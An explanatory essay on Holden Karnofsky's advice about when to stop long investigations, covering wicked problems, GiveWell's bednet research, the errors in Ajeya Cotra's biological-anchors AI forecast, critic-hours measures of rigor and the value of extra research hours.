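# Knowing when to stop a long investigation: Holden Karnofsky on thoroughness and diminishing returns

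## Why an open-ended investigation has no natural end

The researcher Holden Karnofsky has written at length about how to investigate questions too broad for anyone to finish, such as where to donate or whether artificial intelligence (AI) could make this the most important century in history. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which recommends charities that have good evidence of how much they help people per dollar. He later co-founded and helped to lead Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker whose main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, want to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes. He now works at the AI company Anthropic. According to Harvard's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, his main task there is designing the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments on the risks of more advanced AI.

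Karnofsky's advice on research is spread over four essays on his blog, Cold Takes. *Minimal-trust investigations* appeared in November 2021, and *Learning By Writing*, *The Wicked Problem Experience* and *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* followed between February and April 2022. Most of his examples come from his own work at GiveWell, and he presents the essays as a practitioner's recollections.

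### Problems without a stopping rule

Karnofsky classes his questions as wicked problems, a term from urban planning theory. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) contrasts wicked problems with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, where the task is clear and so is whether someone has done it. Neither is clear when deciding where to put a freeway or what to do about crime. The paper lists ten properties of wicked problems, two of which bear directly on when to stop.

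A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" uses poverty as an example. If poverty means low income, a planner has to ask whether the cause is a weak economy or workers' lack of skills. If the cause is lack of skills, the problem now includes the schools, and the planner has to find out where in the schools the trouble is. Poor health is another possible cause, and it brings in the health services. Each diagnosis already contains a remedy, since deciding that bad schooling causes poverty means deciding that better schooling would reduce it. The facts a planner needs therefore depend on the remedies the planner has in mind, so nobody can write out the whole question before starting to answer it.

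Rittel and Webber concluded from this that wicked problems have no stopping rule. Solving such a problem and understanding it are one process, so nothing marks the point at which a planner understands enough. The causal chains linking social systems also have no end, so more work could always turn up a better answer. Planners stop for reasons outside the problem, when they run out of time, money or patience or decide that their answer is good enough. The argument does not show that a better answer would be worth the extra work, and Rittel and Webber offer no way to judge when it would be.

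Karnofsky uses "wicked problem" more loosely than Rittel and Webber did, for any vaguely defined problem with no clear goal and no way of telling when, or whether, he has reached it. He applies the term to his own reading and writing, which lack many of the properties on their original list. Rittel and Webber stressed that a planner cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then take it back, whereas a researcher can revise a published view. Karnofsky recalls that GiveWell's first recommendations shared no top charities, and very little method, with the version that began to move serious money a few years later. Donors could not take back what they had given on the earlier advice, so the difference from planning is one of degree. Karnofsky keeps the idea that a wicked problem has no natural stopping point. He writes that he could spend his whole life on "any subtopic of a subtopic of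 a subtopic", so learning about a topic is largely deciding how deep to go on each branch and what to skip.

Some philosophers think the term "wicked problem" does more harm than good. Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, point out that writers have applied it to corporate strategy, software design, urban poverty and climate change, and that the 1973 criteria are vague enough to cover every societal problem or almost none. They also reject the contrast with science. Natural scientists face ill-defined problems too, and social scientists have learned a good deal about policy since the 1960s, including from the field experiments on poverty that won Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee the 2019 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics.

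This is a good reason not to treat "wicked" as a diagnosis, and a better reason not to treat it as grounds for pessimism. It weakens the point about stopping much less, because if questions in the natural sciences can also lack a clear finish, the difficulty is more common than Rittel and Webber supposed. Good experiments don't remove it either. Karnofsky's most detailed example begins with randomized trials.

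### The bednet investigation

Karnofsky holds most of his beliefs because he trusts someone. He brushes his teeth twice a day without having read a study of toothbrushing, and he accepts climate change mainly because of who is on each side and how they argue. Karnofsky defines a minimal-trust investigation as one in which the investigator suspends trust in other people's judgments and tries to understand the case for and against a claim directly, ideally well enough to keep up with experts on the narrow part in question. He considers this far more work than taking a class or reading both sides of a debate.

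Karnofsky's example is the claim that long-lasting insecticide-treated nets are a cheap and effective way to prevent malaria, which he helped to examine in GiveWell's early years. The nets keep mosquitoes off people as they sleep, and the insecticide deters or kills the mosquitoes. In randomized trials, researchers gave nets to some people and not to others. A review from Cochrane, whose summaries of medical evidence he calls the gold standard, put the benefit at 5.6 lives saved each year for every 1,000 children protected. A net costs a few dollars. A donor who trusts the review can stop at this simple case, perhaps after considering whether some people use the nets for fishing.

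Karnofsky read the whole review and then many of the trials behind it, some of them old and hard to find. The trial staff had worked hard to make sure people used their nets properly, in some cases visiting every day or week. Charities that hand out nets today do nothing like this, so GiveWell could not tell from the trials whether people were using the charities' nets. None of the trials had tested long-lasting nets, only nets that needed fresh insecticide from time to time. The most recent trial had finished in 2001. Since then, malaria might have become rarer for other reasons, leaving fewer deaths for nets to prevent, and mosquitoes might have evolved resistance to the insecticides.

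Reading the evidence for one claim had raised four more questions, about usage, the design of the nets, the prevalence of malaria and resistance. Each mattered, because if any one of these changes had halved the effect of the nets, a donor would be paying about twice as much for each life saved.

Each question then led to more questions. The data on usage were scattered, and many figures came from asking people, who may have said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. So GiveWell's staff looked for the raw data and for details of how the surveyors had collected it. They asked charities for their records. The Against Malaria Foundation, the most responsive, could share photographs of nets being handed out and hung up, but at the time it had no data on whether the nets stayed in use months or years later, or on malaria cases before and after. The staff also visited distributions.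 Everyone there was keenly aware of the visitors, which limited what the staff could learn, but they noticed that people could collect and hoard extra nets, and that many older nets were full of holes.

The holes raised the question of whether a torn net still protects anyone. GiveWell came to believe that it does, because the insecticide provides most of the protection, possibly by killing mosquitoes after they have bitten the sleeper. This made the question about resistance more pressing, since a torn net gives little protection if its insecticide no longer kills mosquitoes. Karnofsky adds that he can no longer remember how they reached the conclusion about torn nets, so he now has to take a central finding of his own investigation on trust.

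Some people told GiveWell that all this was unnecessary, because malaria fell wherever charities handed out nets. The staff looked into that claim too, but were not convinced. In at least one case, the malaria figures were estimates from a model that assumed malaria would be lower where there were more nets, so the reasoning was circular. A new trial would have been the most direct way to settle the question. But the researcher who wrote the Cochrane review told GiveWell that there was a strong consensus against further trials on ethical grounds, and doubted that any committee would approve one.

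After all this, Karnofsky's view was close to the one he started with. He thinks people use their nets as intended perhaps 60 to 80% of the time, which is comparable to the rate in the trials despite all those visits. He also thinks the nets probably have roughly the effect GiveWell estimates. Insecticide resistance still worried him, though nets with newer insecticides have since come into use. He last worked on the question around 2012 and calls his understanding outdated, so the case is more useful as an example of how research goes than as evidence about nets.

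It illustrates well how the questions multiply. Some arose because the conditions of the trials differed from those of the decision, as they do for almost any study a donor might rely on. Others arose because someone had to check how each new piece of evidence was produced. Readers ordinarily stop checking when they reach a source they trust. A reader who trusts Cochrane has no reason to read the underlying trials, and one who trusts a survey does not ask for the raw data. An investigator who sets that trust aside has to find another way to stop. Aiming to keep up with experts on a narrow part of the subject helps a little, but the investigator still has to decide how narrow that part is.

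In hindsight, a donor who had stopped at the Cochrane review would have done nearly as well on nets. Karnofsky counts the nets investigation among those from which he learned least, and says that at GiveWell a close look at a charitable program usually left far more doubt. But he doesn't count how often the extra digging changed a recommendation, so it is hard to say how much the average investigation of this kind is worth.

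Karnofsky claims two benefits for the practice, and neither requires settling the question. One is a better sense of what and whom to trust. After enough digging in social science, he came to expect that most claims to be "proven" or "evidence-backed" are overstated, and that comparisons not based on an experiment often mislead. For example, people who eat a lot of vegetables tend to do many other things they are supposed to do, so their good health may owe little to the vegetables. He also uses a small area he knows well to identify people who reason carefully about it, and then trusts them on the rest of the subject. He admits that this can go wrong, because an outsider can misread the small area and a very good expert may never have looked into it.

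The other benefit is a reminder of how much work real understanding takes, and so how rarely anyone has it. Karnofsky estimates that 99% of what he believes rests on trust of some form. His only evidence for both benefits is his own impression, and he calls the practice "subjectively" the most useful he has found. If he is right, an investigation can be useful without ever being complete.

### No agreed unit of work

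A researcher outside the university can't simply borrow academics' sense of when to stop. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained why in a January 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She worked on what the organization calls worldview investigations, which study the big questions that determine how it divides its money among broad outlooks, such as helping the poorest people alive today or protecting the long-term future. Established academic fields, she said, give new members a feel for how big a result has to be, and how complete an argument, before it makes a paper. People sometimes call this unit a "publon". Her own work had no such unit, partly because it was new and partly because of the kind of work it was, so it was much less clear "when you're done".

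Karnofsky makes a similar observation about scale. A question like where to donate belongs to no established field, and it raises a huge number of subquestions, each of which could be the subject of many papers. An academic can publish a study of net usage in one district and leave insecticide resistance to the entomologists, but a donor can't set any of the subquestions aside, because the money has to go somewhere and the choice depends on all of them. The publon is a convention about papers that lets a malaria researcher stop without anyone supposing that the question of malaria is closed. That makes it another of the outside reasons for stopping that Rittel and Webber described.

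Cotra's main project at the time was a forecast of when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She had expected to do a fairly simple evaluation of arguments from Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. She had an internal draft by November 2019, but she didn't face a flaw in her central question until she began writing the public version in early 2020. The question was how much computation it takes to train such a system. There is no single amount, because better algorithms keep lowering it. She had to ask instead how much computation training would take with the algorithms of 2020, and treat later improvements separately. She found out what the question was by trying to answer it, much as Rittel and Webber said happens with poverty.

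Academic standards also led her to spend effort on the wrong things. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she described a habit of "defensive writing". Because she knew machine learning experts would read the report, she would write ten reasonable pages of machine learning theory, although the forecast depended on messier judgments that no textbook covered.

Cotra does not regret most of the extra research, and she doubts that researchers should guess a number of hours at the start and stick to it. Some of the complications she ran into improved the report, but others would have taken weeks and taught her little, and she found it hard to say how a researcher should tell them apart.

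## How much rigor is enough

A researcher who can't tell in advance which complications will be worth the effort still has to decide how good the finished answer must be. Karnofsky warns against trying to back every claim with rigorous, conclusive analysis when a question has as many subquestions as where to donate: "that way madness lies". Even on bednets alone, GiveWell had to rely on estimates for much of what it wanted to know.

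### The best available answer

Karnofsky prefers to aim for the least rigor that still makes a piece the best available answer to its question. Rigor here means how well a conclusion, and the writer's stated confidence in it, stand up to checking. By this standard, a guide for donors can contain rough estimates as long as donors cannot find better guidance elsewhere.

The economist Herbert Simon had described something similar in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for instance, might set a price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this "satisficing" in a 1956 paper.

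Unlike the seller's price, Karnofsky's bar depends on rival answers. If someone else publishes a better analysis, a piece that met the bar last week no longer does. Where nobody has written anything careful, a fairly rough piece can pass. He also keeps working past the bar when the extra work takes little effort. He often tells colleagues that they needn't answer an objection thoroughly but should if it's quick, and he admits that these shifting standards make him frustrating to work with. Simon's bar could move too, rising when good options were easy to find and falling when they were scarce, but a satisficer stops looking once an option meets it.

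Karnofsky means this advice for people who are already thorough. He thinks most people who write about important questions cite evidence they haven't examined carefully, and he would give them very different tips. He wants writers to understand the strongest parts of both sides in detail before they cut anything. He also wants reasoning transparency, which means telling readers what a conclusion is based on, how much the writer checked and how confident they are.

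### Counting a critic's hours

To judge how rigorous a particular draft is, Karnofsky considers how hard it would be for a critic to demonstrate that the conclusion is significantly off in a particular direction, or that it is far less robust than the writer claims. He answers in hours, for three kinds of critic:

- **A-hardness** is the fewest hours that literally anyone in the world would need.
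- **B-hardness** is the fewest hours for anyone who isn't very hard to reach, including people who know the topic well.
- **C-hardness** is the fewest hours for a reasonably smart critic who doesn't know much about the topic and looks for flaws alone.

Widening the pool of critics can only lower the minimum, so A-hardness is never higher than B-hardness, and B-hardness is never higher than C-hardness.

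Karnofsky gives no worked example, so this one uses an imaginary report on bednets and invented hours. The writer states with confidence what it costs to save a life. A smart donor who knows nothing about malaria has heard that people fish with the nets. To show that the estimate is wrong, the donor would have to find out how common fishing is and how much it changes the cost. If the writer has already dealt with usage, the donor might need 20 hours to find an objection that works. An entomologist who answers emails from strangers knows which districts have resistant mosquitoes. In three hours, she could show that the charity works in several of them and that saving a life there costs much more than the writer says. There may also be a survey manager with unpublished records of the program's nets falling apart within a year, who could make the case in 30 minutes. The report therefore has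 a C-hardness of 20 hours, a B-hardness of three hours and an A-hardness of 30 minutes.

Karnofsky recalls that GiveWell became much more successful, for example at keeping its donors, once the staff could answer an hour of donors' questions satisfactorily. Each answer had to show that the staff had thought about the question more or harder than the person asking, and that they had good reason to think a better answer would take them significant time, perhaps 10 to 100 hours or more. He puts GiveWell's C-hardness at that point at at least 10 hours or so. He considers this a significant achievement, since plenty of uninformed people happen to know something about an unusual aspect of a topic. By 2022 he guessed that GiveWell's A-hardness was over 100 hours.

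The later figure is a much stronger claim than a tenfold increase suggests. It means that nobody alive, including the entomologist and the survey manager, could show a serious fault in less than 100 hours, so a single counterexample would refute it. The hour of questions is better evidence because real donors asked them, though Karnofsky is working from memory and GiveWell may have kept more donors for other reasons.

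The donor test also measures something slightly different from hardness, because an answer that GiveWell would need a long time to improve can take a critic less time to refute. Ethical concerns ruled out new trials of nets, so a much better estimate of their effect was nearly impossible to get. But one good dataset on resistance could still have shown that the existing estimate was too high.

### Hard to refute and still wrong

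A report can take a critic more hours to refute without being more accurate. Padding adds hours because the critic has to read the report first, and so does leaving out where the figures came from. Reasoning transparency is the obvious remedy, but it can both lower and raise the number of hours. A writer who admits to spending one afternoon on a number saves critics time by showing them where to attack. But the writer is also claiming less robustness for that number, so a critic gains nothing by showing that it is shaky and has to do the extra work of showing that it is wrong, and in which direction.

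A writer can therefore raise the hours by claiming less as well as by checking more. In Karnofsky's own example, "These are the best charities" becomes a claim that they are the best by stated, imperfect criteria. He notes that when a report makes only modest claims, a critic often has to show that it is "basically noise". The other half of his standard keeps this from rewarding writers who claim nothing, since an empty answer is seldom the best one available.

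Blind spots are harder to guard against. A-hardness covers everyone in principle, including people who share none of the writer's assumptions, but the writer usually estimates it by imagining the objections of people they already know. If those people all make the same mistake, the estimate will be too high, and more checking by the same people won't correct it.

### Cotra's forecast as a test case

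Karnofsky gives a real example of his measure in a footnote, which links to a long debate over whether one of the key inputs into his views on transformative AI was suggestive or just noise. He doesn't name the input, but it is almost certainly Cotra's 2020 forecast. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, his answer to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he called her method the biggest "non-trust-based input" into his thinking about when such AI would arrive.

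Cotra told 80,000 Hours that before her forecast, Open Philanthropy had relied on Karnofsky's 2016 judgment that transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He had formed it in discussions with technical advisers. Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then worked out when developers could afford that much. Nobody knew the requirement, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, the "biological anchors". One started from the computing power of a human brain, and another added up the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. To project what developers could afford, she combined growth in spending, the falling price of computation and improvements in algorithms that get the same result from less computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the 169-page report's estimates as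 a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in 2010. Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors, and he expected some new way of building AI to make estimates based on computation irrelevant. Karnofsky replied that most of this was an attack on assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made, and that people who expected AI sooner for other reasons need not change their minds because of her report. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses he had heard, but still valued the method for setting limits on the date. Defending the report by claiming less for it made it much harder to refute.

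The forecast went wrong on algorithmic progress, which neither man had put at the center of the argument. Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of its inputs with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Because growth compounds, a gap of that size puts the forecast off by a factor of more than 200 after five years. Her estimates of spending and prices were close, but she had assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

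Not everyone agrees that the forecast has failed. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that could speed up the world economy's growth about tenfold, to 20 or 30% a year. In December 2025 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for something so extreme, and gave 2045 as his own median. If he is right, Cotra's date will have been about right despite a badly wrong input. By 2022 Cotra herself had moved her median earlier, to 2040, and she later told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outdo the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s.

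Cotra had told readers that, of the report's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was one paper on image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress toward transformative AI, and warned that some readers would prefer to assume a faster rate. The blogger Nostalgebraist praised her openness but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things".

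Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had two more years of data and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster. He also noticed that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for inputs like this one, which made her forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones Alexander now treats as the middle of the range.

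In Karnofsky's terms, the report was easy to fault for overconfidence. A careful reader with no special knowledge could learn from Cotra's text that a key number rested on a single paper, and then see that the final probabilities didn't reflect this. Showing that the dates were too late was much harder, because it required data that didn't exist in 2020. A single count of the hours needed to fault the report hides this difference, because the easier criticism determines the count.

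### Whether more hours would have helped

More research of the same kind would probably not have caught the error. Cotra knew of only one other paper that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, and its data mostly came from before the deep learning boom. Even taken at face value, the 16-month figure would have given her a gain of about 68% a year, far below 200%.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built the updated model to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. An engineer on the project described its history in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online discussion Yudkowsky started in December 2025. The basic model and argument were in place by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and checking robustness, but his estimate of algorithmic progress was still far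 too low.

Cotra might have done more good by spending a few hours on a formal sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to see how far the answer moves. Astral Codex Ten suggests she could have run one by using ranges instead of single values. It would probably have shown how much her answer depended on algorithmic progress. Her central date would still have been too late, but she would have had reason to give early dates a higher probability. She had already gone some way toward such an analysis by discussing which inputs mattered most and giving readers tools to change them.

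The amount of work in a report can also hide where it might be wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) explains why rough estimates with many steps are often reasonably accurate. If each of five inputs is off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is off by a factor of about 4.6. This fails if one input is wildly wrong, or if the errors all point the same way, as Alexander found Cotra's did. A commenter on the post added that any bureaucracy can produce 169 pages of equations and graphs, but getting the right answer takes a different kind of knowledge.

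Yudkowsky (2025) blamed a blind spot shared by Open Philanthropy's staff, who he said were earnest but didn't realize how hard it is to form beliefs uninfluenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". This is difficult to test, and thin data are enough to explain the error about algorithms. But others nearby held different views. In the same discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord said that in 2017 he had asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to plot when they expected AI to match people. The median of the eight answers he reported was 2034. If that proves about right, an informal exercise will have been more accurate than a long report, though the answers ranged from 2024 to 2079 and included no model that others could correct.

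Forecasters can also find out much sooner whether they were right if they predict things that someone will soon measure. On January 14, 2026, Cotra published predictions for the coming year. About a month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative", and no critic had to spend hours refuting them.

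### When the best answer is too weak to use

The best available answer may still not be good enough to act on. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one defender of Cotra's report called it the worst way of predicting AI timelines except for all the others. Another participant wondered whether it was a mistake to be moved much by an argument that is "kind of crazy", even if no better one exists. An unlikely model doesn't become more likely by being the most detailed one available, and Yudkowsky advised saying "I don't know".

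The defender replied that the report was both the most detailed model and the most informative evidence available. The defender considered it better than intuition and argued that declining to act on it would also have been a choice. Still, the defender thought it would usually be a mistake to adopt the report's probabilities directly, ignore other arguments, or do anything that would cause serious harm if the forecast were somewhat off.

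Another reply is evidently Karnofsky's, since its writer oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk until 2022 and gives Karnofsky's published forecasts as his own. On Cold Takes in 2021, he estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031 and concedes that his earlier forecast may have been bad, but he denies that a bad forecast proves a bad decision. When he has to predict something, he tries to do only as much work as he needs to make good decisions, much as a stock trader works harder on whether to buy or sell than on the full range of future prices. He thought a 10 to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was already more than enough to justify urgent action.

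Tying rigor to the decision gives a better guide to when to stop than counting critics' hours. A forecast can be off by 20 years and still be good enough if a more accurate one would have led to the same grants. Yudkowsky doubts that the grants would have been the same. He thinks funders who see the danger as distant and probably survivable end up paying for papers that do more harm than good. Karnofsky answers that he spent much of 2016 to 2022 working out what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. He adds that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants, because many of them wanted less work on policy.

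## Choosing which questions to pursue and which to drop

A donor who knows which decision the research is for still faces dozens of subquestions and has too little time for most of them. Karnofsky chooses among them by writing down an answer almost immediately, then reading only what might change it. In "Learning By Writing" he says this is probably the biggest difference between reading a lot but retaining little and efficiently forming views whose reasons he remembers.

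### From a bold claim to narrower ones

The method has eight steps, which Karnofsky illustrates with the claim that life has gradually and consistently improved over human history. In step 1 he picks a topic by looking for claims that might be true and would be important if they were. In step 2 he reads a little, usually the one to three most prominent pieces that defend the claim, attack it or review both sides. For this claim, he read the relevant parts of Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, skipping the explanations of why life had improved. He then looked for critics who denied that it had, and found that they wrote mostly about how peaceful hunter-gatherers were.

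Step 3 of Karnofsky's process is to state and defend a hypothesis in writing, long before he is qualified to have one. His first hypothesis was that life had improved throughout history, although the best data covered only the last few hundred years. He argued that the earliest times probably fit the same trend, because hunter-gatherers were very violent and there was no evidence that they lived better. He states these early claims boldly and tries to rebut every counterargument, an effort that "generally fails almost immediately".

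In step 4, Karnofsky lists the weaknesses. All his charts came from books whose authors might have left out charts that showed the opposite. He had only skimmed the criticisms of the evidence on violence. And even if hunter-gatherers were violent, the rest of their lives might have been good, as Wikipedia seemed to suggest. In step 5, he picks one of these subquestions and reads about it. He rarely reads a book or paper from start to finish. He skips around to find the parts most likely to change his mind, and may read those several times.

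Step 6 is to revise the claim or switch sides. Karnofsky soon tried the opposite of his first claim, that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, that agriculture had ruined these, and that centuries of progress still hadn't made up for the loss. He then built the best case he could for it, but he now thinks both versions are wrong.

Karnofsky's step 7 is to repeat steps 3 to 6 many times. He changed his position on gender relations and on violence more than once, and his claims became narrower and more detailed. He concluded that gender relations before agriculture seem to have been bad, though the evidence is far from conclusive, especially for a comparison with today. He also concluded that hunter-gatherers were very violent, but that violence probably got worse after agriculture began and fell only later, at an uncertain date.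 He then returned to the original question and worked through its other parts the same way, including whether his charts were representative.

Writing the claim early reduced how much Karnofsky had to read, because it showed him what the claim depended on. "Has life gotten better?" is a separate question for each measure of quality of life in each period, so ten measures and ten periods would make a hundred questions. Once he had written that a huge number of charts showed improvement over the last few centuries, he could see that studying any one chart closely would hardly matter, because the claim would hold without it. The claim depended much more on the evidence about hunter-gatherers and on whether a different collection of charts would look the same.

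James Montavon, a reader who commented on Karnofsky's essay, had noticed the same thing while writing updates about COVID. Many of the policies and public statements that had made Montavon angry turned out not to matter for helping people judge their risks.

There is also some evidence from medicine. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999) describes research on how doctors reach a diagnosis. Medical students who said they concentrated on collecting information thoroughly were significantly less accurate than average. The chapter's explanation is that an explicit hypothesis makes the search more efficient. But weaker students may collect more information because they don't know what to look for, so the result doesn't prove that the strategy caused the errors.

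### The danger of an early answer

Someone who writes the conclusion first may spend the rest of the project looking for support for it. The Center for the Study of Intelligence warns that analysts typically form a view and then select the evidence that fits, and that people tend to overlook or explain away whatever contradicts their beliefs.

Karnofsky often switches to arguing against his original claim, even when nothing has convinced him that it is wrong. He says he gets further by noticing how he feels about the best arguments for each side than by trying to be even-handed from the start. He doesn't claim to be as good at this as he could be.

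*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) gives some support to the reply. In its experiment, 1,261 people in the United States recommended whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. Some read three arguments for merging and three for staying separate, while others read only one side's arguments. People who had read one side felt just as adequately informed as those who had read both, and were slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Half of the one-sided group then read the other side's arguments. About two thirds of them kept their original recommendation, but enough switched to bring overall support for merging close to that of the fully informed group.

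So reading the other side can correct a first impression, at least for a group. But the experimenters gave the participants the missing arguments, whereas a researcher who switches sides has to find them.

The experiment also bears on when to publish. Karnofsky publishes when he can't easily find more problems himself and it is "time to see whether others can". A writer who has seen only half the evidence can reach that point too, and feel just as well informed, so step 8, asking other people for criticism, is essential. Karnofsky starts with people he knows who are likely to be helpful, then goes to experts and the public. Not everyone knows helpful critics. Jeremy Edwards, another reader who replied to Karnofsky, once worked at a think-tank-type organization where colleagues criticized each other's ideas fiercely, but after he left he found almost nobody willing to do it.

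### Two ways to drop a subquestion

Some weaknesses matter to the claim but would take far too long to investigate. One solution is to change the claim, which Karnofsky calls hypothesis rearticulation. His first hypothesis is often too strong to defend without a great deal of work, and the obvious fallback is too weak to interest anyone. He looks for a new hypothesis that is coherent, important if true and possible to argue for. GiveWell did this when it narrowed its claim from "the best charities" to the best by imperfect criteria, so its staff didn't have to compare them with every other charity in the world.

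Karnofsky did the same with the history of living standards. He called the period between the years 0 and 1000 a "mystery" rather than wear himself out trying to establish how life changed in each part of the world. He argued that nobody should be confident in any of a few tempting stories about the period.

But changing the claim can hide a failure to answer the original question. Donors who ask where to give want the best charity, and many will take "best by these criteria" to mean the same thing. If the researchers chose the criteria because the data were easy to get, the difference could be large. Karnofsky's "mystery" avoids this problem because readers can see that he has left a thousand years unexplained. Writers who narrow a claim can also avoid it by restating the original question and explaining how much of it the new claim answers.

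The criteria also need defending, so a researcher who lists criteria to avoid one hard question may have taken on another. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Marshall Ingwerson complained that Karnofsky sometimes moves through his criteria too fast. His example was an earlier discussion of whether artists today can match Beethoven. The answer might depend on how deeply and widely a work moves people, how much other artists admire its craft, or how much they build on it. Ingwerson thought the Beach Boys' album *Pet Sounds* did well on the last two but was doubtful about the first.

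The other way to drop a subquestion is to postpone it openly. Every GiveWell report used to end with a long section called "Questions for further investigation". One such question was whether governments spend less on bednets when charities pay for them, in which case a donation might partly replace public money. Karnofsky would ask a colleague whether they would rather spend another 100 hours on the question or write a few sentences giving their best guess, add the question to the list and move on. Sometimes they chose to spend the 100 hours. He believes GiveWell got to nearly all of the listed questions over the years.

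### When another hundred hours are worth it

Karnofsky doesn't give a formula for this choice. The nearest he comes is his advice to do "whatever extra investigation is worth the extra time" and otherwise finish. Spelled out, the rule is to continue while

*chance that the work changes the conclusion × value of the change > value of the same hours spent elsewhere.*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GiveWell is considering 100 hours of research on government spending. The research has a 5% chance of changing which charity GiveWell recommends, and if it does, the donations will do 20% more good. An hour of staff time is worth $100 on other projects, so the research costs $10,000.

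If donors will give $500,000 because of the recommendation, a better choice of charity is worth $100,000. Multiplying that by 5% gives $5,000 as the value of the research, which is less than its cost, so the staff should write the few sentences instead. If donors will give $5 million, the same research is worth $50,000 and the staff should do it. The evidence and the question are the same in both cases, but the research is worth more than it costs only when donations exceed $1 million.

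The staff can also assess parts of the work separately. Suppose three of the five percentage points come from the first 10 hours, perhaps spent calling a few health ministries. With $500,000 at stake, those hours are worth $3,000 and cost $1,000. The other 90 hours are worth $2,000 and cost $9,000. GiveWell should make the calls and then stop, even though all 100 hours together would be a bad deal.

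This way of counting leaves out some benefits. Research that confirms a recommendation may persuade donors to give more. Staff may also learn from it whom to trust on the next question, a benefit Karnofsky values highly.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand how likely the research is to change the recommendation or how many hours it will take. To judge the likelihood, the staff need some idea of what they will find. Karnofsky says he has very little ability to tell when a project will be done, and that after a massive deep dive he often realizes most of the time he spent wasn't necessary.

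People also have a poor sense of what their own conclusions depend on. In one study that the Center for the Study of Intelligence describes, stock analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities and then said how much weight they had given each kind of information. In studies of this type, a statistical model fitted to the experts' judgments has always described those judgments better than the experts' own explanations did. Experts tend to overestimate the influence of minor factors. The psychology paper *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) supports the same conclusion. A researcher who asks "Would this change my mind?" may therefore answer yes too readily.

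The rule is still useful for working out how accurate a guess has to be. In the example, if donations are $5 million, 100 hours are worthwhile when the chance of changing the recommendation is above 1%. If donations are $500,000, the chance has to be above 10%. The staff may be unable to choose between 4% and 7%, but they don't need to, because both estimates justify the work at $5 million and rule it out at $500,000.

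### What a researcher does with the hours

The rule treats all hours of research as alike. Karnofsky's estimates for reading suggest that they differ enormously. In *Reading books vs. engaging with them*, he guesses how much of a 500-page serious nonfiction book he would understand and retain after various kinds of work. He thinks he would get 10% from just the title and the sentence or two people usually say to introduce the book. The last column below shows how many percentage points per hour each option adds to that 10%.

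| Kind of work | Hours | Understood and retained | Points gained per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read reviews and discussions, not the book | 2 | 25% | 7.5 |
| Skim the book | 3 | 12% | 0.7 |
| Read it quickly | 8 | 13% | 0.4 |
| Read it slowly | 16 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Work through a debate between its critics and author | 16 | 33% | 1.4 |
| Read it slowly three times, three years apart | 48 | 33% | 0.5 |
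| Write one's own summary, with counterarguments and a verdict on each key point | 50–100 | 50% | 0.4–0.8 |

By these figures, spending 16 hours on the critics' debate adds 23 points, compared with 5 for 16 hours of slow reading. Working through the debate means finding the passages the reviewers are arguing about, checking the footnotes and writing down who is being fairer, with supporting quotations. Much of the benefit comes early, though. Someone who has already spent two hours on the reviews gains only 8 more points from the remaining 14 hours, or about 0.6 points an hour.

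Returns don't always diminish. The first slow reading adds 5 points, but the second and third together add 18 in twice the time. Karnofsky explains that it's hard to notice the important parts of a book before seeing the whole argument and thinking about it for a while. A reader who judged by the first slow reading alone might stop just before the more useful ones.

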